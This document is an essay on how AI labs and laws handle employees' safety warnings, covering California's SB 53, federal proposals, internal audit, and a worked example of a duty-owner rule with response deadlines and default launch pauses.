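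California's SB 53 requires monthly updates only for people who use the anonymous process. When two OpenAI employees emailed executives about monitoring, the law may have protected them from retaliation, if their jobs and the danger qualified, but it would not have entitled them to an update because they wrote to the executives directly. Nearly all warnings that staff post in a chat also carry no right to an update. A lab can fix this by having managers log any warning they receive as if it had come through the formal channel.

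### Proposals in Congress and inside companies

Federal law adds little so far. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect people from retaliation for reporting AI dangers. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from the same month, shows only one enacted AI law, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

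A broader federal law could weaken the duty to respond. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give the government power to block models and would override state AI laws. If it overrode California's rules on employee reports without replacing them, the requirement for monthly updates would end. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more recent proposals that would set up a federal regulator for advanced AI but leave stronger state laws in place. It also reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, who could ask to see a sample of staff warnings and the replies.

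A company could also change who receives concerns. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that labs should set up an internal audit team to check how well they manage risk. Internal auditors normally report to the board instead of senior management. Schuett suggests they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, which would let Marta bypass a launch manager who won't listen.

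Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and that managers can capture the auditors. Auditors who handle alarms themselves also can't independently judge how well the lab handles them. They tend to work on a schedule of months and may not know how a training filter works. It seems better for engineers to answer alarms within days, while auditors hear appeals and check a sample of closed cases. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy has no appeal process, a gap this arrangement would address.

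### What companies have shown in practice

Most of this evidence is the text of policies and laws. Companies describe channels, protections and sometimes deadlines, but the zeros for measuring effectiveness suggest that none has published how often it meets them. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. AIWI campaigns on the subject and its claim lacks figures, but the claim is plausible given how few staff at one New Jersey hospital understood a route that had existed for a year.

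A company's treatment of its staff can differ greatly from its policy. The Future of Life Institute calls Meta's policy scores reasonable but says the company undermines them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

The institute's benchmark for a healthy culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That is worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether staff think raising a concern would change anything.

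Official figures will help only a little. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The summary will cover only reports that reached the state, so a company that answers its staff well and a company that frightens them into silence could both have zero reports in it.

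### One message under a stricter rule

A lab doesn't have to wait for a law to set itself a faster rule. Suppose Marta's lab adopts this one:

- Each week one engineer is the duty owner, and the launch chat shows that person's name at the top. The owner replies within two working hours to any message that claims an unhandled risk.
- The owner restates the claim as a question that somebody can check, and asks a person who can check it to spend up to an hour on it by the end of the next working day.
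- If there is no written answer by then, the alarm passes to the release director, who has the right to delay the launch.
- If there is still no answer when only enough time remains to fix the problem, the launch waits.

Marta posts at 10 o'clock on Monday, and the launch is on Tuesday of the following week. She writes that the training log lists the biosecurity questions and answers, that this matters only if the filter missed them, and that she can't open the filter's settings.

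Priya, the duty owner, replies before noon that she has taken on the alarm but hasn't checked it yet, so nobody in the chat can take silence to mean that all is well. She rewrites the message as a question, "Did the filter remove these files before training this model?", and asks Tom on the data team to answer it by Tuesday evening.

If Tom finds the files among those the filter removed, Priya posts his finding and a link to the filter's output. In that case, the alarm was unfounded and took about an hour and a half of two people's time. Priya also asks Marta whether the answer covers what she saw, in case there was a second set of files.

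If Tom finds that the filter searched the wrong folder, Priya takes the result to the release director on Tuesday evening. The evaluations team writes new questions and reruns the test on Wednesday and Thursday, so the launch may still go ahead on time. An answer after three months would come too late, because the lab can fix the problem easily only in the first few days.

Tom might also find that a day of records is missing. He then can't show that the alarm is false, so the lab shouldn't close it. The release director can order the rerun or accept the risk, but has to write down the decision and the reason for it.

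If Tom is ill and nobody looks at the warning, the release director gets the alarm on Wednesday morning. The rerun takes two working days, so it must start by Friday morning to avoid delaying the launch. If nobody has answered by then, the last line of the rule postpones the launch. Without that line, a missed deadline would have the same effect as a refusal, and the model would launch with the warning unanswered.

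Default pauses need not be common. Suppose staff raise 40 alarms a month, and four of them concern something the lab could pause. If owners and directors meet their deadlines 95% of the time, the lab will have one default pause every five months. If they meet them only 70% of the time, it will have more than one a month, which gives executives a good reason to free up more of the owners' time. For the other 36 alarms, passing the matter to someone more senior is enough.

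The parts of this rule come from elsewhere. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitors has a deadline and a default, and the hospital teams that any nurse can call have a named responder and the authority to act. But nobody seems to have tested all the parts together on staff warnings at a lab, and the rule could fail in several ways.

### Overload, empty replies, strategic alarms and leaks

The obvious worry is the workload, since spending half a day on each of 40 alarms a month would occupy one person full time. If the first look takes an hour and only a quarter of the alarms need another half-day, the total falls by half, to 80 hours a month. Staff will probably raise more alarms if the rule works, so the lab might soon need someone full time anyway. A company that spends billions on computing can afford this, but the arrangement will work only if the company takes other work away from the owner.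 Owners should also be able to merge duplicate alarms.

A deadline can also produce replies written only to meet it, such as "Thank you, the team is aware," which would meet a two-hour deadline without settling the question. The lab can require each closing reply to state the question, who checked it, what they looked at and what the lab decided. An auditor can then repeat the check on ten closed alarms each quarter. If a fifth of all replies are empty, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one. The auditor should look especially closely at alarms closed in the last hour before a deadline.

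Some people may raise alarms for tactical reasons. If unanswered warnings pause a test by default, an engineer who needs the computing power for their own project could question a rival team's test to delay it. Any such delay should be kept short. The engineer gains almost nothing from a checkable claim that the test's owner can refute in an hour, because an answer prevents the pause. Vague claims are harder to refute, so the owner should be able to ask for something specific before the response deadline starts running, provided the owner helps a sender who has noticed something real but can't yet describe it.

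Punishing staff who raise warnings for tactical reasons is riskier than tolerating them. OpenAI's policy sensibly withdraws protection only from people who raise concerns they know to be false. A manager under pressure will find it easy to see bad motives in anyone who threatens a launch date. An engineer acting out of self-interest can also be right about a problem such as a filter's settings, and checking those settings will give the same result whoever raised the concern.

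Written answers also leave a record of known risks, which could leak or which a court could demand. Company lawyers may prefer that the release director phone Marta instead of writing that the lab accepts the chance of a worthless test. A phone call would protect the company, but the next engineer couldn't learn what the lab knew or why it went ahead. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a biosecurity test could help someone who wants to cause harm. Priya can keep the questions and the filter's output in a restricted file and post in the chat only who checked the claim, what they concluded and whom to ask for more.
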